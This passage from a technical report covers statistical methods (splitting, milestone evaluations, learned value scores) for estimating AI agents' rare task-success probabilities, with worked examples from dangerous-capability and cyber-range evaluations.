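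Xun and colleagues doubt that most unwanted behaviours have a useful intermediate score, because an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't. Yang and colleagues agree that a failure may have no natural score, and add that training one requires examples of the failure. But they argue that many rare events may have a looser signal, such as the probability of a delete command when the failure is data loss. The toxicity experiments avoid this problem because the classifier that defines the event already gives every text a graded rating. However, the rating alone did worse than naive sampling on the stories, so a score that defines an event well may still be a poor guide to reaching it.

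All these texts are much shorter than an agent's run. The replies in PosteriorBench have at most 50 tokens, while a run of 200 commands with 100 tokens each would have 20,000, not counting the output the agent reads. Length is a particular problem for methods that change the model's probabilities, because they multiply together a weight for every token. If each token's weight varies independently with a relative variance of 1%, the relative variance of the whole weight is 0.64 after 50 tokens and about 10^86 after 20,000. Resampling along the way can limit this growth, and splitting avoids it because it never changes the model's probabilities. But splitting needs a score that can predict success thousands of tokens ahead, and none of these experiments tested a score that far ahead.

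## Milestones in evaluations of AI agents

Some evaluators already use a simple form of splitting on AI agents. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method to test agents for dangerous capabilities, such as acquiring resources without human help. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe how it works:

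1. The task's author divides it into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, the evaluator prepares a state in which the earlier milestones are already complete, using a solution written by a person.
3. The evaluator starts the agent several times from that state and records how often it passes the milestone.
4. The evaluator multiplies the success rates.

In terms of splitting, the importance function is the milestone count, and the task's author sets the levels by choosing natural subtasks. The agent is run equally often at each milestone, so this is a fixed-effort design. It differs from ordinary fixed effort mainly in that the runs start from prepared states, not from states that earlier runs reached. Phuong and colleagues used Bayesian estimates of the success rates so that a milestone that no run passes doesn't reduce their product to zero.

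### A comparison with end-to-end runs

Højmark and colleagues describe the milestone method as related to subset simulation, because both multiply the conditional probabilities of nested events. In their tests, they drew each starting state at random from the runs that had passed the previous milestone. This procedure involves no Markov chain sampling, so it is closer to fixed-effort splitting than to subset simulation. If they restored the states correctly, the product of the success rates should be an unbiased estimate of the chance of passing every milestone in order.

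They tested it on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, using GPT-3.5-turbo for four tasks and GPT-4o for the other six. The tasks involve running Python code, using a terminal, and solving logic and mathematics problems. For each task, they made 100 end-to-end runs of up to 30 messages, plus 100 runs per milestone. Between milestones, they saved the text of each successful run and the number of messages it had left.

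They graded the end-to-end runs in two ways. The strict grading required the correct answer at every milestone, in order, while the other was based only on the final answer. The last column of the table is derived from the two sets of grades.

| Task | Milestones | Strict success rate | Milestone estimate | Success rate by final answer | Successes that missed a milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
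| Agent script | 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 3% | 67% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 30% | 36.4% | 40% | 25% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20% | 17.6% | 25% | 20% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72% | 66.6% | 76% | 5% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38% | 31.7% | 48% | 21% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46% | 39.2% | 79% | 42% |
| Food sales | 2 | 73% | 76.9% | 95% | 23% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 27% | 24.8% | 29% | 7% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58% | 55.6% | 91% | 36% |
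| Double then double | 8 | 96% | 95.2% | 96% | 0% |

With strict grading, the milestone estimates were good. The end-to-end success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for only one task, agent script. One of 100 runs succeeded on that task, while the upper end of the interval was 0.3%. This is weak evidence of an error, because a true rate of 0.3% would produce at least one success in 100 runs about a quarter of the time.

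When runs were graded by final answer, the milestone estimate was below the end-to-end rate for all ten tasks, and for seven of them the end-to-end rate was outside the interval. Some of these gaps could be chance, since the end-to-end rates also come from only 100 runs each. The gaps for marathon pace and Collatz sequence are small enough to be chance, but those for scavenger hunt, food sales and freon volume are too large. The last column is more reliable because it compares two gradings of the same runs. Across all ten tasks, 121 of the 582 successful runs (21%) missed at least one milestone.

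Højmark and colleagues deliberately picked sequential tasks that suit the method, and they expect more underestimation on realistic ones. An agent that debugs a large program, for example, can often start with any of several bugs. Even in their sequential tasks, an agent could bypass a milestone. One subtask had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier steps still had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing correctly. An agent could also solve a subtask but forget to submit the answer.

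These tasks aren't a good test for rare successes. Only one task, agent script, had a success rate below 20%, and evaluators need the milestone method most on tasks where they see no successes. The share of successes that miss a milestone could be larger or smaller on such tasks.

Højmark and colleagues also prove that, if stages are independent, N runs per milestone give a variance no larger than that of N end-to-end runs. Their proof uses the approximate sum of variance terms, but the inequality holds for the exact product too. With four milestones, however, the milestone method uses 4N starts and the end-to-end method uses N. For the same number of starts, a very uneven sequence of milestones can still give a higher variance than naive Monte Carlo.

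Phuong and colleagues used a second method for tasks that the agent couldn't solve with milestones. In expert best-of-N, the model writes several possible next messages, and an expert checks them from most to least probable and picks the first that seems to make progress. Picking the ith message multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i+1)). This factor is never above 1/2, even at a step where almost any message would work. On the double then double task, in which the agent submits 1 and keeps doubling it, the method estimated a success rate of 0.4%, but the end-to-end rate was 96%. Its estimates were too low on all ten tasks and correlated little with the real rates.

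### Successes that bypass a milestone

Suppose 10% of runs pass a milestone and 10% of those go on to solve the task. Of the 90% that never pass the milestone, 1% solve the task by another route. The true success rate is 1% + 0.9% = 1.9%, but the milestone estimate averages 1% because it counts only successes that pass the milestone. More runs would reduce the estimate's variance but not this bias.

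The milestone data don't limit how large this error can be. If 10% of the runs that missed the milestone succeeded by the other route, the true rate would be 10% and the estimate would still average 1%. When the starting states come from real runs, a bypass can only make the estimate too low, because the runs that reach every milestone and succeed are a subset of all successful runs. In a test for dangerous capabilities, underestimating the rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

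### Prepared starting states

Starting every run from one prepared solution replaces the distribution of entry states with a single state, which can make the estimate too high or too low. In the software task, 1% of runs reach milestone 2, and their average committor of 1% gives the true success probability of 0.0001. Suppose the evaluator now starts all later runs from one prepared state at milestone 2:

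- If the state has a short, clear test and plenty of commands left, its committor might be 1.9%. The estimate would then be 0.00019, almost twice the true value.
- If the test uses a framework that the agent handles badly, the committor might be 0.3%. The estimate would then be 0.00003, less than a third of the true value.

The agent script task shows how much the starting state can matter. Only seven of the 100 runs passed its first milestone, all with poor solutions, and every attempt at the second milestone continued from one of those seven. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. Only one end-to-end run in 100 passed both milestones, which is too few to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

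The errors multiply when there is a prepared state at every milestone. If each of three prepared states doubles the agent's chance of passing the next milestone, the final estimate is eight times too high.

A prepared state can also remove something that normally carries over between milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a single hidden factor decides the outcome of every attempt. For instance, 10% of runs might start with a correct understanding of the program and pass both milestones of a task, while the rest pass neither. A fresh agent starting from a prepared state would then pass each milestone 10% of the time, and multiplying the two rates would give 1% instead of the true 10%. Copies of real entry states avoid this problem if the saved conversation includes that understanding.

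To check for such errors, *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends multiplying the conditional success rates measured at checkpoints and comparing the product with the success rate of uninterrupted runs. In its example, the predicted rate is 72% and the actual rate is 30%. The product makes sense only if a single run could pass through all the checkpoints. No run could do so if, for example, one prepared state stores the data in a database and the next stores it in text files. When full successes are too rare to count, an evaluator can make the same comparison for the first one or two milestones.

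Uneven conditional probabilities are a less serious fault than a bypass or an unrepresentative start, because they increase the variance without biasing the estimate.

### When every run fails

Multiplying milestone rates can produce a very low upper limit on the success probability from very few runs. On Phuong and colleagues' "Implement paper" task, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at all four milestones. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the reported upper limit was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed end-to-end runs would give an upper limit of about 9% at a similar confidence level. The much lower limit therefore depends on the assumptions that justify multiplying the rates.

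That limit applies to a single run, but an agent in use may be able to try again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the same record to calculate how many attempts an agent can make before the limit on its chance of completing the task rises above 1%, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. The agent can make at least 169 attempts if a failure sends it back to the start, but only ten if it keeps the milestones it has already passed.

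Both figures assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or use another route. They also assume that, whatever has happened before, its chance of passing a milestone is never higher in use than it was from the prepared state. The test doesn't check any of these assumptions.

### Published step counts

Recent evaluations often report partial progress, but seldom in a form that gives conditional probabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 completed steps, so the other seven averaged 17 to 18 steps.

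The average doesn't show where those seven runs stopped. If the agent must complete the steps in order, all three of these patterns give three finished runs and an average of exactly 22:

| Where the seven unfinished runs stop | Steps with a pass rate below 100% |
|---|---|
| Two after step 17, five after step 18 | Step 18 (8 of 10) and step 19 (3 of 8) |
| One each after steps 5, 10, 15, 18, 22, 26 and 28 | Seven steps, with rates from 9 of 10 down to 3 of 4 |
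| Three before completing step 1, four after step 31 | Step 1 (7 of 10) and step 32 (3 of 7) |

An evaluator would place the levels very differently in each case. AISI also plots the range from the lowest to the highest run, which might rule out some patterns but doesn't show how many runs passed each step.

In general, if S_k is the probability of completing the first k steps, then

average number of steps = S_1 + S_2 + ... + S_32.

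The conditional probability of step k is S_k/S_(k-1), with S_0 = 1. The average therefore gives one equation for 32 unknowns, and the success rate S_32 gives a second.

The average number of steps completed can't predict the success rate of a model that hasn't finished a run. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average without finishing a run. If it had the same chance of completing each step it reached, that chance would have to be about 95.3%, which gives a success rate of about 22%. But if nearly all runs stop at the same very hard step, the average could be the same with a success rate of one in a million.

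An evaluator who knows how many runs completed each step can calculate the conditional success rates, but multiplying them doesn't improve the estimate of overall success. If R_k of N end-to-end runs complete step k, the product is (R_1/N) × (R_2/R_1) × ... × (R_m/R_(m-1)), which simplifies to R_m/N, the naive estimate. The step counts can help the evaluator choose levels, but the variance falls only if the evaluator then copies the runs that reach those levels.

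Step rates also depend on the model version and the token budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten runs. GPT-5.5 finished three of ten, up from two of ten in earlier results reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%, so small differences mean little. The April runs had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. These models finish this range often enough to estimate their success rate directly, so splitting would be more useful for weaker models or harder ranges.

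Other benchmarks also report partial progress. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, averages the fraction of checkpoints that an agent completes, so a run that passes only the first two of four checkpoints scores the same as one that passes only the last two. *ColorBench* (2025), which tests agents on mobile phones, divides the number of successes at each type of subtask by the number of times the agent attempted it. This rate is closer to a conditional probability because it leaves out subtasks that the agent never reached. However, it combines subtasks from different tasks, so the rates can't simply be multiplied to estimate success on any one task.

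*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives partial credit for subtasks in long command-line tasks. Across 17 models, many runs made real progress without finishing, which is the situation splitting is designed for. The average run took 89 minutes and cost $10.80 in model calls. At that price, 4,000 end-to-end runs would come to about $43,000, so an evaluator would have a strong reason to reuse partial runs.

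### Saving and branching agent runs

Several systems already save agent runs partway and resume them, mostly for purposes other than estimating a probability. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) presents DIVERT, which tests customer-service agents against a simulated user. Before each user message, DIVERT saves the conversation, the agent's state, the state of its tools, the simulator's context and the random seed. A language model then picks a point in a finished run where a different user message might change the outcome. DIVERT generates three alternative messages, chooses the one least similar to the original, and continues the run from there.

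In airline tasks with two full runs each, adding eight branches per task raised the number of failures found per 100,000 tokens from 15.0 to 19.7. The number of tasks with at least one failure rose from 37 to 44, partly because there were more runs. The per-token figure already adjusts for the number of tokens used.

DIVERT is designed to cover more kinds of behaviour, so its failure rate doesn't estimate how often the agent fails with ordinary users. It selects unusual user messages without weighting the results to correct for this, and it chooses branching points based on how the run continued. An evaluator could use the same saved states for splitting by keeping the original user simulator, fixing the levels beforehand and giving each copy a new random seed.

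Saving the state is harder when an agent can change a whole computer. *SPROUT* (2026) notes that many methods for branching during training restore only the conversation, so the agent may remember editing files that no longer contain the edits. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, saved complete virtual machines. In one task, the agent's progress was in a database outside the code repository. Four of five new runs from a complete copy of the machine succeeded, while all five runs that restored only the code changes failed.

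Their main experiment tested whether branching from saved states would solve more tasks. On five command-line tasks with five attempts each, branching succeeded in six of 25 attempts, while fresh retries with the same token budget succeeded in 17. This isn't evidence against splitting as a way to estimate probabilities, because success on these tasks wasn't rare and the new runs started without the earlier agent's conversation. It does show the drawback of leaving that conversation out. In one case, a new agent used about 190,000 tokens to continue from a saved machine, while a successful fresh run needed about 90,000. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and Graviet works for Daytona, whose software the experiment used.

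*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that saves both the software state and the agent's context at verified milestones. The system resumes runs from these states to collect training examples for tasks that ordinary runs didn't solve.

### Redesigning a milestone sequence

The evaluator should first make sure that no success can bypass a level. One way is to count a run as reaching a level when it passes that milestone or any later one, including final success. In the earlier example with two routes, 10% of runs reach the level through the milestone and 0.9% by solving the task directly, for a total of 10.9%. Of the runs that reach the level, 1.9/10.9, or 17.4%, succeed. Multiplying 10.9% by 17.4% gives the correct overall success rate of 1.9%.

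This removes the bias, but the variance may still be large if the second route is very rare. The result of each experiment would then depend on whether any run happened to complete the whole route without help from a level. The evaluator can reduce the variance by adding a milestone on that route to the same level. In the software task, some agents might find the fault by reading the code instead of writing a test. Level 2 could then include any state in which the agent has submitted a working test or identified the faulty line. The two kinds of state should have similar committors.

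If the agent can complete subtasks in any order, levels should be based on the number completed. Suppose a program has four bugs and successful agents fix them in random order. A milestone sequence that requires one particular order would include only one success in 24. But every successful run must reach one, two and then three fixed bugs, so those counts are valid levels. The same level may still include states where only easy bugs remain and states where the hardest one is left.

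Next, the evaluator can use a pilot to merge easy milestones by multiplying the conditional success rates along the sequence and placing a level wherever the product falls to about 0.2. For example, a task with 32 steps that each have a 75% chance of success has an overall success probability of about 1/10,000. A level every five or six steps gives six levels, which is close to the best number for full-cost starts. Merging milestones also reduces the number of states the evaluator has to save.

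Dividing the hardest stage takes more knowledge of the task. The evaluator can read the runs that got furthest and look for an event that every success must include but few runs reach. Suppose a stage has a success probability of 0.001. If 90% of runs reach the new milestone, the remaining stage still has a probability of only 0.0011. If 3% reach it, the remaining stage has a probability of 0.033, so the milestone divides the difficulty almost equally. The evaluator should also check that most of the 3% can still succeed.

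Detecting these milestones from files and logs is better than asking the agent to report them, because asking may suggest a plan to the agent. Højmark and colleagues kept their comparison fair by telling the agent to submit intermediate answers in both the milestone and the end-to-end runs, but an agent without these instructions might have a different success rate.

Some hard stages have no suitable milestone, either because success depends on one sudden idea or because progress is gradual and has no clear subtasks. When progress is gradual, a score finer than a milestone count could still divide the stage.

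## Learned progress scores for AI agents

A trained model could score progress more finely than a milestone count. Researchers already train many such models, mostly to improve agents rather than to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good outcomes, a model called a critic often estimates how well a run is going. Process reward models rate the intermediate steps of a run. Model judges are general language models that researchers prompt to rate those steps.

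### Value functions as committors

A critic estimates the value function, the average total reward the agent will still collect from each state. If the only reward is 1 at the end of a successful run, the value of a state is the probability that the agent succeeds from there, which is the committor. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this identity for text-based tasks with a limit of 40 steps.

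The identity requires that rewards are undiscounted, that the continuations come from the agent under evaluation, and that the critic's input includes everything that affects the outcome. The last condition is rarely met in practice. The critic used by Gao and colleagues takes as input the task, the step counter, the current observation and the five most recent observations and actions, but not the simulator's internal state. At best, it gives the average committor of all states that share these inputs. That average is still a valid importance function, but it puts states with different committors on the same level.

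Several other groups train models to estimate quantities close to the committor, the probability of success from a given state. *AgentPRM* (2025) scores a step partly by the expected chance of success after it. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) defines the value of a tool call as the expected chance of success after the call, and learns it by comparing alternative calls. *GraphHCA* (2026) uses the logarithm of the success probability, which ranks states in the same order as the committor.

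### How trained scores differ from the committor

Many critics discount future rewards, multiplying a reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step before it arrives. If that number is 0.99 per command, a state with a committor of 2% whose successes take 150 more commands has a value of 0.0044. A state with a committor of 0.5% whose successes take ten more commands has a value of 0.0045. The two values are nearly equal, although the committors differ by a factor of four. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) adds a second output to the critic, which is undiscounted and trained directly on whether each run succeeded, and an evaluator would want to use that one.

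Other models score actions instead of states. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare the probability a model gives to an action after reinforcement learning with the probability it gave before. They prove that, for an optimally trained model, the logarithm of this ratio is proportional to the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the model's average action in that state. Adding up the advantages along a run doesn't give the committor, because

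change in committor = advantage of the action + luck in the environment's response.

If an agent searches the web and the right page happens to come up, its chance of success may rise tenfold, but the search was no better an action than if the page had been missing. When successes are rare, luck of this kind may account for much of the progress. (The advantage also refers to a training objective that penalises departures from the earlier model, so it isn't exactly a difference in success probability.)

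A model judge's scores also depend on the question it is asked. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, showed judges complete runs of household tasks and asked about each action. When they asked one judge whether the task would succeed, actions that completed a subgoal averaged 0.63 and actions that changed nothing averaged 0.58. When they asked whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30. The second question was better for training agents, but it is wrong for splitting. A run that has passed three milestones and then issues a useless command is nearly as far along as before, so its score shouldn't fall by half.

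These judges could also read what happened after each action, which a splitting score must not use. Hiding the later events made the judges underrate preparation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues looked at successful runs in which the agent still had to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it in place. One judge gave the next action an average score of 0.59 when it could read the whole run, but 0.41 when it could read only the run so far. The other five judges also gave lower average scores when the later events were hidden. A score that underrates preparation has the same defect as the length of the shorter queue in the two-queue example.

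Some benchmarks evaluate judges by their agreement with people. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) compares judges' assessments with human labels of which subgoals each step served and whether the step made progress. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) uses human labels of step quality and finds that models have trouble distinguishing neutral exploratory steps from errors. Even perfect agreement wouldn't make a judge's score a committor, because a person may consider a program nearly fixed when one test still fails, although the agent under evaluation can almost never fix that kind of fault.

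### Accuracy on partial runs

The usual measure of how well a method predicts an agent's success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run gets a better score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) notes that reported values are often between 0.85 and 0.94, but shows that these values can come mostly from differences between tasks.

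They give an example with two software tasks, one solved in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run its task's success rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, although it can't distinguish any two runs of the same task. In their datasets, more than 99.93% of the success-failure pairs came from different tasks or different agents. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same agent, monitors that predicted early in the run had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55. Splitting also compares runs of one task by one agent, so 0.50 to 0.55 is the relevant range. Predictions improved later in the run and were better for weaker agents.

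Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked web research agents to state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the end of the run predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tested, including confidence, averaged above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all still averaged below 0.70. They attribute the weaker predictions before the end partly to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, agents abandoned a line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and confidence in an abandoned line is a poor predictor of the final result.

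Critics also have trouble ranking alternative actions from the same state. Gao and colleagues tried several actions at randomly chosen states and continued three runs after each. Among 195 pairs of actions with different success rates, the critic ranked 57% correctly. It ranked 11 of 12 pairs correctly when one action succeeded in all three runs and the other in none. The overall figure probably understates the critic's accuracy, because three runs give only a rough estimate of an action's success probability. If two actions have success probabilities of 60% and 40%, the worse action will do better in about a quarter of the cases where their results differ. Even a weak ranking can produce gains that accumulate over a run. Choosing among four candidate actions by the critic's value of the next state raised the success rate from 57% to 70%.

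Liu, Kai and colleagues ran a similar test on two benchmarks and found that a standard critic's rankings were close to random for decisions far from the end of the run. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports that model judges' accuracy in choosing the better of two runs collapses when the transcript is longer than about 32,000 tokens. A run of 200 commands could easily exceed that length.

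A good score can still have a low AUROC. In the software task, the two kinds of entry state at milestone 2 have committors of 1.9% and 0.1%. Even the exact committor would have an AUROC of only about 0.73 there, because most runs from the better states fail too. If all states had the same committor, no score could do better than 0.5. An early AUROC of 0.55 could therefore mean that the monitor misses real differences between runs, or that there are hardly any differences yet. In the second case, splitting at that point would add little variance, but there would also be no better runs to copy.

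None of these studies measures accuracy on tasks where success is very rare. A comparison within a task requires at least one success, and a task with a success probability of 1/10,000 has only a 0.1% chance of producing one in ten attempts. Such tasks therefore almost always drop out of the analysis, even though splitting would be most useful for them.

### Agentic Monte Carlo

No published study appears to have used a learned score to estimate an agent's very small success probability by splitting. The closest test is a method that resamples agent runs by a learned value, which Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) present in *Agentic Monte Carlo*. It works as follows:

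1. Run the agent on a set of training tasks, and train a value model to predict the reward still to come from each state.
2. Start 15 runs of a new task in parallel.
3. At selected steps, weight each run by how much its estimated value has risen, and draw 15 runs with replacement in proportion to these weights.
4. Continue the drawn runs to the end and return the one with the highest reward.

The method changes which runs continue but not how the agent acts. The table compares it with taking the best of 15 independent runs, and with a version that uses an untrained model to estimate the value. The benchmarks are WebShop (online shopping), SciWorld (science experiments) and TextCraft (crafting items in a game).

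| Benchmark | Agent's model | Best of 15 | Prompted value | Trained value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.403 | 0.418 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.519 | 0.522 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.311 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.616 | 0.640 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.533 | 0.506 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
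| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.889 | 0.815 | 0.790 |

The trained value beat the best of 15 in eight of the nine settings, while the prompted value was about as likely to lower the score as to raise it. An untrained judge may therefore not be good enough.

The largest gain was for the Llama agent on TextCraft. A single run scored 0.10 on average, the best of 15 runs scored 0.30, and resampling by value scored 0.54. If the score is the share of tasks solved and every task had a 10% chance of success, the best of 15 would have scored about 0.80, so many of the tasks must have been much harder for this agent. The gain from resampling despite these harder tasks is encouraging for splitting, although successes were still far more common than one in 10,000.

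The trained value model did worse in only one setting, where the agent already solved most tasks. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the agent's runs there were short and similar, so the model had little variety to learn from and the method mistakenly dropped some good runs.

The method is designed to improve the final result, not to estimate a probability. Since the agent's own behaviour doesn't change, an evaluator could in principle correct for the resampling weights and obtain an unbiased estimate of the success rate. Hwang and colleagues report no such estimate, and their results don't show how much it would vary between experiments.

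### What splitting needs from a score

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents that succeed 22% of the time predict a 77% chance of success. This overconfidence would do no harm in splitting if the predictions still ranked the states correctly. In contrast, *EarlyEval* (2026) studies stopping runs early and predicting their outcomes, so prediction errors directly affect the evaluation's result.

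The score must distinguish states near the hard step, where all committors are small. Suppose a judge rates the chance of success in whole percentages. For a task with p = 1/10,000, every state with a committor between 0.01% and about 0.5% should get a rating of zero. This range covers more than 40% of the difficulty on a logarithmic scale, and the evaluator couldn't place any levels inside it. One remedy is to ask for a yes or no answer and use the probability the judge assigns to "yes", as Liu, Zhu and colleagues do with one of their models. This gives a much finer scale, but the evaluator still has to check that small differences on it are meaningful.

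A judge may also give different ratings to the same state. The evaluator should therefore ask for a rating once, save it with the state, and let every copy inherit it. The noise is then part of the run's history, and the estimate remains unbiased. Rating the saved states again can introduce bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs reach a level, half of them with a committor of 1.9% and half with 0.1%. If the evaluator rates them again and keeps only the half with 1.9%, but still records that 10% of runs reached the level, the estimate will be 0.19% instead of the true value of 0.1%.

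Even with saved ratings, noise can make a level useless. If the evaluator rates a run after each of 200 commands, and each rating has a 1% chance of being far too high, about 87% of runs will cross the level at some point without having made progress. Rating runs only at a few checkpoints or requiring two high ratings in a row would reduce this problem.

### Training data when successes are rare

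Yang and colleagues point out that a useful score must be informative for unfinished and failed runs, but final outcomes in rare-event data give little guidance on how to score them. An evaluator therefore needs training signals other than final outcomes.

One option is to get more successes from the same agent by making the task easier, for example by telling it which file contains the fault. The agent's habits stay the same. But if finding the file was the hard step, the easier task provides no examples of that search, so the score can't be trained to recognize promising searches. The evaluator could remove the help in stages, with the same risk of growing errors as in the ocean study. No published study appears to have tested this approach for agent scores.

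Training on other tasks is more common. Hwang and colleagues trained their value models on other tasks from the same benchmark. A model trained this way may mostly learn which tasks are hard, and that doesn't help rank runs of a single task. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) counter this by including in the training data pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, matched by how far along each run is.

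A stronger agent can provide many successes on the actual task, but its committor differs from that of the agent under evaluation. The stronger agent might have a 60% chance of success from one state and 50% from another, while the agent under evaluation has 0.01% and 2%. A score trained on the stronger agent's results would then rank the two states in the wrong order. The stronger agent may also never enter the dead ends that commonly trap the weaker one.

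The available evidence on applying a learned score to a different agent comes from easier conditions. Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained a failure monitor on one agent's runs and used it on three others. It reduced token use by 15% to 20% across the four agents, with a target of stopping only about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. But these agents solve between 48% and 67% of the tasks, so none has a success rate close to zero. Hwang and colleagues trained value models on runs by Llama models and used them to guide GPT-4.1-mini. The gain over best of 15 was between half and three quarters of the gain from training on GPT-4.1-mini's own runs.

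The score may work better if the evaluator takes intermediate states from the stronger agent's successful runs, continues from them with the agent under evaluation, and trains on the results. The labels would then describe the agent under evaluation, and many of the states would be close enough to success for it to succeed sometimes. These states may not resemble those the agent reaches by itself, but this affects only the quality of the score, since the final estimate would use entry states from the agent's own runs.

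Search can also produce successful runs. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues) tries several actions at each turn and keeps those with the best task-specific feedback, to get better runs for training agents. Labels from such runs would make a progress score too optimistic, because an ordinary run has only one attempt at each turn.

Intermediate levels provide training examples without requiring another agent or task. If 10% of runs pass the first milestone, 1,000 runs give about 100 examples of passing it. Wang, Lyu and colleagues use a finer signal. They replay the agent's commands, run the hidden tests on the program as it stood at each stage, and train the monitor to predict the share of originally failing tests that pass at that stage. Adding this target consistently improved the monitor.

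A model trained only to predict whether a run will reach the next milestone can misrank states by their chance of eventual success. Suppose one state has a 20% chance of reaching the milestone and a 1% chance of success after that, while another has a 5% chance of reaching it and a 20% chance of success after that. Their committors, or overall chances of success, are 0.2% and 1%, but the model would score the first state much higher. Alternating between splitting and training could correct this once some runs succeed.

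Intermediate levels are probably the best place for most evaluators to start, because the data come from the agent and task being evaluated. States from a stronger agent would be most useful where the agent under evaluation never gets past a certain point.

### A test with repeated restarts

Before relying on a score, an evaluator can test whether states with similar scores really have similar chances of going further:

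1. Choose several entry states with nearly the same score, each from a different original run.
2. Start n copies from each, with fresh random numbers, and continue them until they reach the next level or fail.
3. Count the successes from each state, and calculate the variance of these counts.
4. Divide it by nq(1-q), where q is the overall fraction of copies that succeeded. This is the variance that chance alone would produce.

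If all the states are equally good, the ratio should be close to 1. If their chances of success have a relative variance of v, the formula for the two sources of variance at a level implies that the ratio will average about

1 + (n-1)vq/(1-q).

Suppose the evaluator starts 50 copies from each of 20 states at milestone 2, and 100 of the 1,000 copies reach milestone 3. The counts for the 20 states are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9. Their variance is 10.6, compared with 4.5 expected by chance, so the ratio is about 2.4. If all the states were equally likely to lead to milestone 3, a ratio this large would occur less than once in 1,000 such tests. To check this without tables, the evaluator can repeatedly assign the 100 successes to the 1,000 copies at random and count how often the ratio is at least this large.

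The states clearly differ, but not by enough to matter much. Solving the formula for v gives about 0.25. If the committors varied by the same amount, the variance contributed by this level would rise by about 28%, and its standard error by 13%. The evaluator should therefore consider the size of v as well as whether the result could be due to chance.

The same data can test a replacement score. The evaluator rates the 20 states with the new score and checks whether higher-rated states tend to have more successes. If the ten highest-rated states accounted for 70 or 80 of the 100 successes, the new score would be measuring something the old one missed. The evaluator should then confirm the result on new states, especially after trying several scores.

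A test that ends at the next level can't detect differences that matter only later. Running the copies to the end of the task would detect them, but it needs many more copies. With committors of 1.9% and 0.1%, v is 0.81 and the average chance of success is 1%. With 20 states and 50 copies per state, the average ratio would be only 1.4. Chance alone produces a ratio above 1.6 in 5% of tests of that size, so the difference would usually go unnoticed. With 200 copies per state, the average ratio would be about 2.6, but the test would take 4,000 starts, as many as the whole splitting experiment.

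If no copy succeeds, the test can't compare the states. Zero successes in 1,000 copies shows only that the average chance of success across these 20 states is probably below 0.3%. All 20 might have a committor of 0.01%, or 19 might be dead ends and one might have a committor of 0.2%. Either case would produce no successes about 90% of the time, but v is 0 in the first and 19 in the second. The sample may also contain no viable states. If only 1% of entry states are viable, 20 chosen at random will all be dead ends 82% of the time.
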